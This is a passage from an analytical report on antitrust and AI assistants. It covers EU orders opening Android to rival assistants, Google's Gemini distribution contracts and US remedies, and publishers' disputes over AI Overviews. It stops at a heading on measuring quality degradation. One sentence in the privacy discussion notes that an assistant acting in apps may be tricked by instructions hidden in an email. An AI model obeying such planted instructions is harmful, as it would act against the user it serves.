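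- **Wake word.** A user can start Gemini by saying "Hey Google" while the phone lies on a table. The phone listens for the phrase with low-power hardware, and Android has reserved that route for privileged software. An ordinary app would have to keep the microphone running, which drains the battery and which Android restricts.
- **Screen context.** Gemini can look at what is on the screen, so a user reading about a restaurant can ask whether "it" is open on Sunday. Android lets users choose another default assistant, which can see some of the same material, but an app that is not the default cannot.
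- **Actions in apps.** Gemini can send a message or create a calendar entry in another app. A downloaded rival generally needs the cooperation of that app's maker, or has to hand the user over to finish the task.

The ability to act in apps may become the most valuable form of access. ChatGPT can write a good answer on any phone, but an assistant that books a table and tells the other guests has to work with several apps. If Gemini is the only assistant that can do this smoothly, people may prefer it even when a rival's model is better.

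Google warned when the proceedings began in January 2026 that further rules could compromise users' privacy and security. The risk is real, because an assistant that reads the screen may see bank balances and private messages, and one that can act in apps may be tricked by instructions an attacker has hidden in an email. A dishonest developer could also use an always-available microphone to eavesdrop on users.

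Article 6(7) lets a gatekeeper take measures to protect the integrity of its system if they are strictly necessary, proportionate and duly justified. Much depends on whether a danger comes from rivals in particular or from the function itself. Hidden instructions can mislead Gemini too, so they are a reason to ask for the user's approval before any assistant sends money, but a poor reason to let only Gemini act. A security review for developers who want the most sensitive permissions would be easier to defend, as long as Google did not use it to delay competitors.

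Google has until 1 August 2027 to carry out most of the measures. Users should begin to benefit in July 2027, according to Euronews' *EU orders Google to share search data, open Android to AI rivals* (2026). Meta had five working days, but it only had to restore an existing service, while Google has to build and test new interfaces. Even so, if Gemini is as well placed as the Commission believes, the delay gives users another year to get into the habit of using it.

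Apple has the same duty for the iPhone. The Commission's detailed instructions to Apple in March 2025 mainly covered connected devices, such as watches and headphones, and the procedure for developers to request access to a feature. They therefore give makers of assistants less than the Android decision does. In Japan, which has a similar law, Apple lets people use the iPhone's side button to start a rival voice assistant, which shows that some opening is possible.

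### Access to search data

On the day of the Android decision, the Commission specified how Google must share data from its search engine. The duty, in Article 6(11) of the DMA, covers what people search for, which results they see and what they click on. It matters for assistants that search the web, because a record of which pages people found useful helps developers rank sources.

In *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*, Rijo (2026) describes the flaws in a dataset that Google had offered since March 2024. The dataset left out any query that fewer than 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed in identical words over the previous 13 months, which removed more than 90% of distinct queries. The data was also about four and a half months old on average when a buyer received it, and gave no location more precise than the country.

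The threshold protected privacy, since a rare query may contain a person's name and illness. But it was especially unhelpful to makers of assistants, because hardly any two people put a long question to a chatbot in exactly the same words, whereas many type "weather Paris" into a search engine. The Commission rejected this method and ordered Google to release fresher, more detailed data daily, with contracts and audits as additional safeguards. It also rejected Google's attempt to exclude AI chatbots and its proposal to base the price on the data's value. Rivals will pay a price based on Google's costs and can have access for five years, starting in January 2027. Google has appealed against both July decisions.

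Anonymisation is a bigger problem here than it was for WhatsApp, because users can choose whether to message an assistant that Meta readmits, but not whether their searches end up in a dataset. If that data leaks, a contract cannot reverse the disclosure.

### Why an access claim is easier to bring

An enforcer who alleges self-preferencing has to compare how a platform treats its own service with how it treats others, and then separate the effect of that treatment from the quality of the service. Even the first step is disputed for AI Overviews. In the WhatsApp case, however, the Commission could point to a contract term that barred rivals from joining after 15 October 2025. It did not have to decide which assistant was better to see that users could no longer choose between Meta AI and ChatGPT inside the app.

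The remedy is also simpler in access cases. The Commission could order Meta to restore its old terms, whereas an order to treat rivals equally on a results page leads to long arguments about design, as Google's European search pages have shown. Access cases therefore suit interim measures, which work best when there is an earlier arrangement to preserve.

American law offers excluded rivals less protection. A rival could compare Meta's ban to the end of the joint ski pass in Aspen, because Meta also abandoned a voluntary arrangement. But the Aspen company gave up profitable sales, whereas Meta earned nothing directly from the assistants' replies, so it could argue that it was only cutting an expense. The rival would also need to prove that Meta has monopoly power in the United States, where WhatsApp faces strong competition from Apple's messaging service.

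Even in Europe, the advantage disappears when a platform's owner has never given any outsider the kind of access a rival wants. Meta opened the business API to outsiders, but it has not offered them the blue circle or a place in WhatsApp's search bar. A rival that asked for the same button would have to argue that the relevant platform is WhatsApp as a whole, and Meta would reply that it built the button for itself and that *Bronner* applies. Google could make much the same argument about the space at the top of its results page. An access claim would not address publishers' complaint, since they are already in Google's index and object to what Google does with their articles.

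## Paid defaults and exclusive distribution

A company can also use contracts to get its assistant onto other companies' products. Google makes Android, but Samsung decides what the side button on its phones opens, so Google pays Samsung to choose Gemini. In the simplest contract, a company pays a phone maker, wireless carrier or browser developer to make its product the *default*, which opens unless the user picks another. An exclusivity clause goes further and stops the partner from carrying a rival. A bundled licence is a form of contractual tying, in which the partner gets something it needs, such as the Play Store, only if it also takes the assistant.

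Under American law, a plaintiff challenging exclusive contracts has to show that they close off a substantial part of the market, even when the defendant is a monopolist. In *United States v. Microsoft*, the appeals court said that section 1 usually requires foreclosure of roughly 40% or 50% of the market, but that a monopolist's contracts can violate section 2 at a lower share. EU law presumes that exclusive dealing by a dominant firm is harmful, but an enforcer can still lose. In 2022, the General Court threw out the finding in *Google Android* against Google's exclusive payments to phone makers because the Commission's analysis of their effects was flawed.

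### Google's search contracts

Google paid its distribution partners more than $26 billion in 2021, and paid Apple alone an estimated $20 billion in 2022, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) on remedies. Apple made Google the default search engine in Safari, and Mozilla did the same in Firefox. Android phone makers had to take Search and Chrome to get the Play Store, and earned a larger share of Google's advertising revenue if they preloaded no other search engine.

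In August 2024 Judge Mehta held that these contracts had unlawfully preserved Google's monopolies in general search and search text advertising. Half of all US queries went through defaults covered by the contracts. Rivals therefore missed queries they needed to improve their results, and had less reason to invest. Mehta treated the browser defaults as exclusive even though users can change them, so the case depended partly on how many users do.

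### Gemini's place on Samsung and Motorola phones

Google was signing contracts for Gemini before the remedies hearing in the search case. Under an agreement that took effect in January 2025, Google pays Samsung for phones on which Gemini is preinstalled and opens when the user holds the side key or says "Hey Google". Samsung can earn fixed monthly payments that depend on usage targets, a fee for each activated device, and a share of Gemini's subscription and advertising revenue. It can still install other assistants and give them a different wake phrase or a spot on the home screen.

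Under a more modest deal with Perplexity, Motorola agreed to preload Perplexity's app on new phones, but not on the home screen, and without a wake phrase. In 2024, Google had given Motorola marketing money that Motorola could not spend on promoting rival assistants. Days before the remedies hearing opened in April 2025, Google sent letters to Motorola, AT&T and Verizon confirming that they could install rival AI products and still receive their payments.

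A separate antitrust case against these contracts would have been difficult, because the Samsung agreement is not exclusive and OpenAI put Gemini's share of the US market at only 7% in December 2024, the month before the agreement took effect. The US limits on Gemini were instead part of the remedy for Google's conduct in search.

### Why the limits extend to Gemini

Google accepted some restrictions on Gemini, but argued that generative AI was outside the markets in the case and should be excluded from most of the remedy. Mehta answered that a court may forbid conduct of the same type as the violation, so Google could not use "the same anticompetitive playbook" again. Chatbots also perform some of the functions of a search engine, and he thought they might become the competition that search had lacked for a decade. Apple's Eddy Cue had testified that Google searches in Safari had fallen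 for the first time in 22 years, probably because of chatbots.

Mehta relied on the Microsoft case, where the remedy covered server software because it posed a similar threat to Windows, even though that software had played no part in the liability finding. He also pointed out that Google was building AI Overviews and AI Mode into Search. This integration counted against Google here, although it helps the company in a tying case.

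The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) followed on 5 December. For devices sold in the United States, Google may not:

- license the Play Store or any other app on condition that the partner takes Gemini;
- make payments or licences depend on a phone maker or carrier keeping out a rival AI product;
- make payment for one placement of Gemini depend on another placement, on the same device or a different one;
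- sign a distribution contract for Gemini that lasts more than a year.

A separate clause places similar limits on deals with Apple and names Siri and Safari. The restrictions cover any Google AI product whose main functions include answering questions on a wide range of topics, so Google cannot avoid them by launching a successor to Gemini.

Google had asked for looser terms on AI than on search. It wanted to be able to withhold Google Maps or YouTube from phone makers that did not distribute Gemini, arguing that it had no market power in assistants and that Microsoft did much the same with Copilot. In a second *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), issued with the judgment, the court found no evidence for the claim about Microsoft and said the remedy was meant to let others compete, not to keep Google level with them. Google also wanted multi-year contracts that partners could leave annually. The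 government warned that Google could discourage partners from leaving, and the court required the contracts to end after one year.

The Samsung agreement does not seem to fit these rules for American phones. It runs to the end of 2027, and Samsung qualifies for payment only if Gemini gets both the side key and the wake phrase.

Rival assistants thus gained protection in the United States without anyone having to prove that Gemini's contracts could exclude them. But Google is still allowed to pay for Gemini to be the default, as long as each deal lasts no more than a year and covers a single placement. It can also keep paying to be the default search engine, which brings AI Overviews with it.

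### What AI had to do with the refusal of harsher remedies

The government wanted Google to sell Chrome at once, and Android later if competition did not recover. Mehta refused, for reasons that had little to do with generative AI. He found that Google's dominance owed too much to lawful conduct, such as building the best search engine, to justify a break-up. Google had not used its ownership of Chrome or Android to impose the illegal restraints. More than 80% of Chrome's users are outside the United States, and the browser relies so heavily on Google's infrastructure that a sale might have ruined it. Even the government's economist expected the sale to move only about 7% of the market to rivals.

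AI mattered more to the decision on payments. The government wanted to ban nearly all of Google's payments for search distribution, and Mehta agreed that the payments gave partners a strong reason never to change anything. But a ban would have hurt the partners. Mozilla feared that it could put Firefox out of business, and phone makers warned of higher prices. Apple said it would still have to choose Google because Google was best for Apple's customers, in which case Google would have kept the default and saved billions of dollars a year.

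Mehta then considered investment in AI. At the liability trial, Microsoft's chief executive had called search the "biggest no fly zone" for Silicon Valley investors. By 2025 AI companies were raising enormous sums, and Mehta thought they were better placed to challenge Google than any traditional search company had been in decades, except perhaps Microsoft. This gave him "hope" that Google would not simply outbid them if they had superior products. He said he would reconsider a ban if competition did not recover.

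Investment may not solve the problem of distribution. The same opinion notes that Microsoft added AI to Bing and believed it had closed the quality gap on desktop computers, yet no new distributor made Bing its default. Neeva, a start-up that built its search engine on AI, left the market for lack of distribution. ChatGPT is a better reason for optimism, because it attracted users without needing default placement.

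### The appeals

Both sides have appealed. Google filed its notice on 16 January 2026 (Bloomberg Law's *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search*), and the Justice Department and a group of states followed on 3 February. Google wants the liability finding overturned, and argues that its contracts never stopped a rival with a better product or offer from winning (MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*). It also asked to pause its duties to share data and supply search results to competitors during the appeal (MediaPost's *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Seeks To Lift Data-Sharing Mandate*).

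The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, supports Google and objects that the decree covers "unadjudicated GenAI markets" (WLF's *United States v. Google LLC*, 2026). If the appeals court agreed, Google could lose the search case and still be free to bundle Gemini. Mehta's best answer is that Gemini does part of the same job as search, and his restrictions for it repeat the ones he imposed for search.

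The enforcers want the appeals court to reconsider whether to ban Google from paying for default status. MLex's *US DOJ, states argue appeal of Google Search ruling* (2026) quotes their argument that Mehta "never determined whether a payment ban was needed". The states say that without a ban, Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). The US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026), filed on 21 October, states that oral argument had not been scheduled. The two sides had jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

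### Apple's deals and the xAI lawsuit

Apple began integrating ChatGPT into its devices in December 2024, in return for a share of revenue. Siri can pass questions to ChatGPT when ChatGPT is better able to answer them. Relations between the companies have since worsened. Zimmermann (2026), in *Apple sues OpenAI over 'pervasive' theft of trade secrets*, reports that Apple sued in July, accusing OpenAI of using stolen information to speed up its hardware work.

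In January 2026 Apple and Google announced a multi-year collaboration in which Google's Gemini models would form the basis of Apple's own models, including those behind a new Siri. Bloomberg had reported that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year. In the search deal Google pays for access to Apple's users, but here Apple is buying technology and putting its own name on the result. The Apple clause in the final judgment restricts what Google can demand when it pays to be the default in Siri, so it probably does not cover this purchase. The competitive concern here is that other model developers lose a very large customer, although ChatGPT and Claude can still reach iPhone owners through their apps.

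Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, and X Corp sued Apple and OpenAI in Texas in August 2025. They alleged a conspiracy to monopolise the markets for smartphones and chatbots, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's X Corp, SpaceXAI resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple* (2026). Their argument resembled the one about scale in the Google case. They argued that ChatGPT, as the only chatbot built into the iPhone, would receive prompts that rivals such as xAI's Grok needed in order to improve. The timing fits poorly with that theory, because ChatGPT already had more than 100 million daily users at the end of 2024, when the integration had barely begun.

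The plaintiffs dropped their claims against Apple on 14 September 2026 without disclosing the terms, but kept those against OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed*). OpenAI asked to see the settlement, saying it might undermine the remaining allegations (Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*). The judge refused, as AppleInsider's *OpenAI won't get to see terms of settlement between Apple and SpaceXAI* (2026) reported four days later.

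### How strongly defaults hold search users

The most useful evidence is a field experiment on American desktop users, reported in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Hunt Allcott and colleagues, 2025). The researchers made some Google users choose between search engines, and Bing's market share rose by only 1.1 percentage points. They paid others to use Bing for two weeks, and 33% of those who accepted preferred to keep it afterwards. They changed the default from Google to Bing for a third group, and many never changed it back.

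The small effect of the active choice suggests that most people stay with Google for reasons other than the trouble of changing a setting. Many believe that Google is better and revise that opinion only after using Bing. Others don't pay attention to which search engine they have, so they stay with the default. The 33% probably overstates how many Google users would like Bing, since people who accept money to try it may be more open to it than those who refuse.

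The US District Court for the District of Columbia used a simulation from this study in rejecting the payment ban, the government's preferred remedy. The simulation made Bing the default in every desktop browser, as might happen if Google could not bid. Google's share fell significantly, but users as a whole were much worse off, because inattentive people who strongly preferred Google ended up with Bing. The strength of defaults had helped the government prove its case, but it also made the ban look risky.

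Google relies on the example of Mozilla, which made Yahoo the default in Firefox in 2014 and later went back to Google because its users wanted it. But most Firefox users installed the browser themselves, so they may be more willing than others to change a setting. Mehta also found that people are less likely to change defaults on phones than on computers, a difference that neither the experiment nor the simulation covered.

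### Do defaults work the same way for assistants?

Google estimated that in late March 2025 ChatGPT received 1.2 billion queries a day without a default, compared with just over 200 million for Meta AI and 140 million for the Gemini app. Meta AI's figure is the more surprising one, because Meta had put the assistant into apps with billions of users. Zuckerberg reported a billion monthly users for Meta AI two months later, which would mean about one query per user every five days. Placement seems to have led many people to try Meta AI without making most of them rely on it.

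Google's contracts are also some evidence that the side key increases use of Gemini, since Google pays Samsung for each phone. But Google might pay partly to keep a rival from getting the key.

The effect of a default probably depends largely on how a person starts a task. People type a search into the browser's address bar without thinking about who will answer it, whereas opening the ChatGPT app means choosing an assistant. A side key or wake phrase works more like the address bar. The evidence from search is therefore likely to apply best to quick requests, such as setting a reminder or asking about something on the screen, and less well to long tasks, such as drafting a report. If assistants increasingly act inside other apps, more tasks may begin with the side key, and the default would become more valuable.

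A version of the Bing experiment could test this by changing which assistant the side key opens and seeing who changes it back. Samsung's payments depend partly on usage targets, so someone must already be measuring how much people use Gemini on those phones. An enforcer could start with that data.

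## Using publishers' content to answer in their place

Google pays Samsung to put Gemini on its phones, but most of the publishers whose articles it uses in AI answers have no contract and get no payment. Google's crawler copies their pages for the search index, and Google uses the same copies for AI Overviews. Publishers complain that they cannot opt out of AI Overviews and stay in the index. A recipe site that wants Google's users to find it must let Google answer from its recipes, and it then loses visits from people who get what they need from the answer. Singh (2026), in *The Government Should Bring the Next Case Against Google for AI*, describes the choice as a slow death, as AI answers reduce a site's traffic, or a quick one outside the index.

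Until June 2026, publishers had almost no way to stay in Google Search while keeping their content out of its AI answers. Google then announced a way to do so, and the argument has since shifted towards payment.

### What a publisher can switch off

The oldest control is robots.txt, a text file that lists which pages of a website crawlers may fetch. Its rules can name individual crawlers, so a newspaper can block OpenAI's crawler and allow Google's. Blocking Googlebot, Google's main crawler, keeps an article out of AI Overviews, but it also removes the article's text from ordinary search, which can then show at most a bare link.

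In September 2023 Google added Google-Extended, a name that sites can block in robots.txt as they would a crawler. Blocking it tells Google not to use the site's pages to train future Gemini models or for *grounding* in the Gemini app, which means giving a model retrieved text to base its answer on. It does not affect Search, which Google considers to include AI Overviews and AI Mode. A publisher that blocked Google-Extended in 2023 could therefore still find its articles summarised at the top of the results page a year later.

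The controls that did affect AI Overviews were designed for snippets, the short extracts under search results. A "nosnippet" tag removes a page's extract and a "max-snippet" tag caps its length, and Google applies the same limits to the text it feeds into an AI answer. But a publisher that uses these tags has to attract clicks with a headline and little or nothing beneath it.

| Control | Effect on AI Overviews | What the publisher gives up |
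|---|---|---|
| Blocking Googlebot in robots.txt | Keeps the text out | Nearly all its visibility in Search |
| Google-Extended | None | A role in the Gemini app's answers |
| Snippet limits | Remove or shorten the text Google can use | The extract under its ordinary links |
| Google's 2026 opt-out | Keeps the text out | Links inside AI answers |

None of these controls undoes the training a model has already had on publishers' content. ExchangeWire's *Google's AI Search, the Crocodile Effect and Publishers' "Exposure"* (2026) makes the related complaint that publishers never opted in, because Google built its AI search from material it had collected when publishers still provided text in return for traffic.

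### The British opt-out and the missing payment

British regulation did much to bring about Google's opt-out. In January 2026 the CMA proposed letting publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews and out of the training of AI models used outside Search. Davies and Cohen, who responded to the consultation, note that the proposals also covered how Google credits its sources. Google announced its opt-out in June, as the CMA ordered it to let publishers restrict the use of their content, according to The Express Tribune's *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026). The CMA's fair-ranking requirement will bar Google from ranking British publishers lower for using such controls.

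A publisher that opts out of AI answers may not get its readers back, even if it keeps its search rank. Wolters Kluwer's *AI Overviews Are Harming Competition, Letting Publishers Opt-out Won’t Help* argues that the publisher will not regain its traffic and will fall behind competitors whose links still appear in the AI answer. Suppose twenty newspapers report the same budget speech and one opts out. Google can write much the same summary from the other nineteen, so readers still have little reason to scroll down, and the newspaper that opted out loses its link in the summary. If all twenty opted out, Google would have much less to summarise, but each newspaper would then be tempted to go back. If they agreed to opt out together, they would risk breaking antitrust law themselves by jointly withholding supply. A publisher with material no one else has, such as its own laboratory tests of washing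 machines, is in a better position.

A right to refuse also does not oblige Google to pay the publishers who stay. It improves a publisher's bargaining position only to the extent that losing that publisher's text would hurt Google. Google has begun a pilot that pays roughly 100 publishers for their contributions to AI Overviews, AI Mode and Gemini, according to PYMNTS's *US Judge Dismisses Publisher Antitrust Cases Against Google Over AI Search* (2026). Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews*, adds that the pilot pays when a publisher's content contributes significantly to certain answers. Google chooses the participants and can end the pilot, so it falls short of the general payment that publishers want.

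### The Commission's case, AT.40983

The European Commission opened a formal investigation into these practices on 9 December 2025. According to the Commission's *Commission opens investigation into possible anticompetitive conduct by Google*, Google may be imposing unfair terms on publishers and video creators, or giving itself privileged access to their content at the expense of rival AI developers. The first theory concerns harm to publishers and creators, and the second concerns harm to rival developers. Publishers also complain that Google is excluding them as competitors by taking their readers, though the Commission did not put it in those terms.

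Article 102 forbids a dominant firm from imposing "unfair purchase or selling prices or other unfair trading conditions". Lawyers call this exploitation, and the enforcer does not have to show that it harmed any rival. Loyens & Loeff's *Formal investigation and alleged anti-competitive practices* reports the Commission's concern that Google may have used publishers' articles without appropriate compensation and let publishers refuse only if they gave up Google Search.

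The closest precedent on the right to refuse is *BRT v SABAM* (1974), in which a Belgian copyright society required composers to hand over all their present and future rights. The Court of Justice held that a dominant society could be abusing its position if it imposed obligations not absolutely necessary for its purpose. Google has to copy an article to index it but does not have to summarise it. Google could argue that AI is now integral to Search, but its opt-out makes that harder, since it can evidently list a page without using it in an AI answer.

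Compensation is harder, because someone has to decide what a fair price would be. In *CICCE* (1985), film producers complained that French television stations paid too little for the right to show their films. They lost, largely because films differ so much in value that an average fee could not show that the fee for any particular film was unfairly low. News articles differ in value at least as much. The Commission has better comparisons than the film producers had, because other AI companies have bought licences from publishers and Google itself now pays some publishers. Google would argue that it compensates publishers by sending them visitors, and the Commission would have to show that those visits no longer match the value of what Google takes.

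**Privileged access.** Under this theory, the victims are companies such as OpenAI and Mistral. Thousands of sites block AI crawlers in robots.txt, but their owners dare not block Googlebot, so Google can answer from pages that its rivals must license or do without. YouTube's rules create the same gap for video. If the problem is unequal access, the Commission could make Google pay for content as its rivals do, but it could also give those rivals the same free access, which publishers would hate.

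A theory that publishers were excluded would need much the same evidence about markets and lost readers as a self-preferencing case, which may be why the Commission preferred the other two theories.

The Commission still seems to be gathering evidence, and EU law sets no deadline for its decision. Over the summer it sent publishers a questionnaire about Google's opt-out, with replies due by 28 August. *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use* (Stanciuc, 2026) suggests that the answers may decide whether the opt-out is enough. *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the groups added their complaint at the end of October, with evidence from the launch of AI Overviews in France on 22 July.

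Even a perfect opt-out would not resolve the case, because it would not address payment or the period before June 2026, when European publishers had only snippet limits to protect them. The Commission can fine a firm for an infringement that has already stopped.

### Why the American suits failed

A monopolist in the United States may generally charge as much as it can, or pay as little, so publishers there must allege conduct that harms competition, not just unfair terms. Three sets of plaintiffs have tried, all before Judge Mehta. Two newspaper publishers, Helena World Chronicle and Emmerich Newspapers, sued in 2023. Chegg, which sells study help, sued in February 2025, and Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, sued in September 2025.

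Chegg and Penske relied heavily on *reciprocal dealing*, in which a firm supplies a customer only if the customer supplies something in return. The theory is old, and John Newman, a law professor, told CJR that Penske was drawing partly on history. The companies argue that Google exchanges search traffic for text, and has used its monopoly to demand text for AI as well. Penske's February 2026 brief also argued tying and monopoly maintenance, according to PPC Land. Under the monopoly maintenance theory, Google protects its position in search by getting free the content that rivals such as OpenAI and Perplexity pay for.

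Google replied that there was no exchange, because it had never "promised to deliver" any traffic, a phrase Search Engine Journal quotes from Penske's account of Google's argument. Google also said that AI Overviews are a lawful improvement to its own product and that it has no duty to index anyone on their preferred terms.

Mehta dismissed Penske's and Chegg's cases on 30 September 2026, having dismissed the newspapers' suit in March. He had given the publishers some encouragement at a hearing on Penske's case. Jason Kint, who heads a trade body for publishers and attended the hearing, reported him saying that the situation "all seems really unfair" and that product improvements "are not immune from antitrust scrutiny". Search Engine Journal had concluded that Penske's case might well survive.

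The reciprocal-dealing claim failed because it requires an agreement, and the publishers only expected traffic. Mehta wrote that "an expectation is not an agreement" and that sending visitors is just part of what a search engine does (Rao, 2026, *Are AI Overviews killing websites?*). The tying claims had two problems. Google does not condition any particular amount of traffic on anything, since a page may rank well or badly for many reasons, and Mehta regarded Search and AI Overviews as a single product, which is also the weak point of a tying case in Europe. *グーグルのAI Overviews訴訟、米連邦地裁がCheggとPenske Mediaの請求を却下* (久遠, 2026), a Japanese account, adds that a claim of attempted monopolisation failed because the plaintiffs had defined the market too vaguely, and that Mehta did not reach their state-law claims.

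The newspapers described the tie differently and lost for a different reason. They said that Google made search traffic conditional on the supply of their content. Mehta held that Google was then acquiring the supposedly tied product, not selling it, so the arrangement was "not a purchase conditioned on another purchase", as Press Gazette reported.

These were rulings on the complaints, before the parties had exchanged evidence, and the plaintiffs can appeal. Mehta wrote that he was not "unsympathetic" to publishers, but that antitrust law could not replace legislation on the economic harm that innovation may cause. The lack of an agreement would matter less in Europe, because Article 102 covers terms that a dominant firm imposes on its own.

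### Google as a buyer

Madhavi Singh, a competition-law researcher at Yale, thinks the publishers lost because they described the conduct badly. She makes the fuller argument with Fiona Scott Morton, a Yale economist and former chief economist of the Justice Department's antitrust division, in *A Roadmap for a Monopolization Case Against Google* (2025), forthcoming in the *University of Pennsylvania Law Review*. They start from *monopsony*, which is market power held by a buyer. They treat Google as a buyer that gets content from publishers in exchange for visits. Because Google dominates search, it also dominates the purchase of content for search, and publishers have to take what it offers.

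They argue that Google acquires two rights from publishers, to index an article and to use it for AI, and will not take the first without the second. This, they say, is both tying and unlawful use of monopsony power under section 2 of the Sherman Act. The theory avoids two problems in the earlier cases. It does not depend on a promise of traffic, because Google withholds a place in the index. It also does not require Search and AI Overviews to be separate products for users, only that indexing and AI be separate uses for publishers. The arrangement looks more like the "purchase conditioned on another purchase" that Mehta could not find in the newspapers' case, although in ordinary tying the weaker party has to make both purchases, and here the buyer is Google.

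Google seems to have buying power, but a plaintiff would still have to prove it. Mehta's 2024 judgment was about Google's power over people who search, and a court hearing this claim would want a market defined from the publishers' side, including the readers they get through apps, newsletters and social media.

There is good evidence for treating the two uses as separate. Publishers sell AI licences on their own, and Google-Extended already distinguishes some AI uses from indexing. But Google has long answered questions on its results page. Singh and Scott Morton trace the practice to a 2006 feature called OneBox, though they describe AI Overviews as a decisive break with what came before. Google could argue that it has always used indexed content to answer questions and has only become better at it. A footnote in their article lends this some support, citing an analysis by Ethan Smith which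 found that in 80% of cases Google had previously shown a Featured Snippet, an extract from one page placed above the links. But a Featured Snippet quotes and credits one site, while an AI Overview can combine eight sites into a text that gives readers less reason to visit any of them.

The new opt-out weakens the premise that publishers have no choice. If it works as Google describes, a court would have little left to forbid, and the dispute would mostly be about damages for earlier years. However, a plaintiff would want to know whether the opt-out stops training as well as display, because Penske alleged that Google trained its search AI even on the content of publishers who had opted out of AI training.

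The weakest premise is that the tie excludes anyone. In *Will Antitrust Law Force Google to Provide Search Without AI?*, Herbert Hovenkamp (2026), a leading scholar of US antitrust law, discusses American schools that want Google Search without AI. He compares them to a customer who wants brownies without nuts and would not have bought the nuts from a competitor either. A publisher that wants no AI company to use its work is in the same position. A publisher that wants to sell to OpenAI instead has a better grievance, but Google isn't preventing that sale, since OpenAI can license the same text that Google has already used.

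Google still has a cost advantage because it gets the text free while its rivals pay, which may let it offer better answers for less. Penske called this raising rivals' costs, but Google's free use doesn't obviously make OpenAI's licences more expensive. It could even make them cheaper, since no publisher can now offer an AI company text that Google lacks. A plaintiff would need evidence that rivals have left the market, or give worse answers, because they have to pay. A plaintiff could instead argue that the harm to publishers is itself the harm to competition. In a 1948 case between beet farmers and sugar refiners, the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act protects sellers as well as buyers. But those refiners had agreed on a price among themselves, whereas Google is acting alone.

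Singh argues that the government should bring the case because its agencies are better equipped than private plaintiffs for a claim this new. Singh and Scott Morton would start the remedy with an opt-in, under which Google could use an article only for purposes the publisher had chosen. They also consider letting publishers bargain collectively, within limits, and having a court or regulator set the payment rate. Both of these measures would address payment, which an opt-out does not.

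### Is this really a question of copyright?

Publishers are asking to control the copying of their work and to be paid for it, which is what copyright is for. The argument is that publishers can sue for infringement if copyright law forbids Google from using an article in this way, and that antitrust should not create a right to payment if copyright law allows it. A white paper from the International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE) treats AI Overviews as part of a much older conflict over news and online platforms, with many of the same parties and arguments. Mehta's remark about legislation is consistent with this argument.

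The argument is strongest against the monopsony theory. If an American court held that writing an AI Overview from an article is fair use, Google would not need the publisher's permission, and it would be odd to say that Google had underpaid for something it could lawfully take. The courts have not settled whether it is fair use. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld Thomson Reuters' win against Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters' material to train a rival legal research product, but that case did not involve a search engine or a summary of the news.

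Copyright also fails to cover part of the publishers' complaint. It protects the wording of an article but not the facts, so a summary that reports a newspaper's discovery in new words may draw readers away from the newspaper without infringing its copyright. Even if Google needed a licence for every AI answer, it could require publishers to grant one free as a condition of appearing in Search, and most might feel they had to agree.

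A very similar dispute arose in France, the first country to put into law a 2019 EU directive giving press publishers a right over the online use of their articles. Google announced that it would show extracts only from publishers who let it do so for free, and most publishers agreed. In April 2020 the French competition authority found that this was probably an abuse of dominance and ordered Google to negotiate. It fined Google €500 million in 2021 for failing to do so in good faith, and another €250 million in 2024, partly because Google had used publishers' content for its chatbot without telling them. In August 2026 a French press association asked the same authority to make Google pay for AI Overviews (Stanciuc, 2026, *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*).

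## Quality degradation as a competitive harm

Publishers object to AI answers because they lose visits. Users may also be worse off if Google shows its own summary where a link would have served them better. Search is free, so Google cannot overcharge them, but it can give them less in return for their attention and data. *Quality degradation* means that a firm makes its product worse for users, and can do so profitably because they have few alternatives. Economists treat it as the counterpart of a price rise.

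European and American antitrust law treat quality degradation differently. Article 102 lists limiting "technical development to the prejudice of consumers" among its examples of abuse, and in *Google Shopping* the Commission relied partly on the risk that users would no longer find the most relevant services. In the United States, a monopolist may generally make its own product worse, just as it may charge a high price. Plaintiffs there use degradation to prove monopoly power or to show the harm done by another act, such as an exclusive contract.

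### Worse, or only different?

Search results can get worse without the search engine intending it. Researchers in Germany examined 7,392 product-review queries on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo and found that a significant amount of the results was spam, according to The Week's *Why Google search results have 'gotten worse'*. Google told Gizmodo that the study covered only product reviews and had found Google improving and doing better than the other two. To call this degradation, an enforcer would have to show that Google tolerated the spam because its users had nowhere else to go. That would be hard to argue if smaller rivals, which have more reason to fear losing users, did worse.

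A design that some users dislike does not necessarily degrade the product overall. Some people add "-ai" to their queries to avoid AI Overviews, which shows that the feature makes Search worse for them, but others may like the summaries. An authority needs to know the effect across all users. It can also ask whether Google could have satisfied both groups, for example with a permanent off switch.

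The 2024 US judgment against Google contains a clearer case involving advertisers. Judge Mehta wrote that "Google's text ads product has degraded in two ways", in a passage quoted in the US Department of Justice's *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*. Advertisers now get less information about which searches triggered their ads, and they can no longer opt out of keyword matching, which shows an ad for searches that resemble the advertiser's chosen words. The court also found that Google had raised prices.

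Quality often has several dimensions that conflict. In a filing described in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Court Document Says Search Quality Continues To Improve*, Google defended its privacy practices as "a reasoned business judgment", arguing that it had kept features that improve results and given users settings to control them. Collecting less data can make results less useful. AI Overviews involve a similar trade-off, because a summary saves time but makes readers less likely to check the source. An authority that looked only at what got worse would find degradation in almost any redesign.

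### How authorities try to measure it

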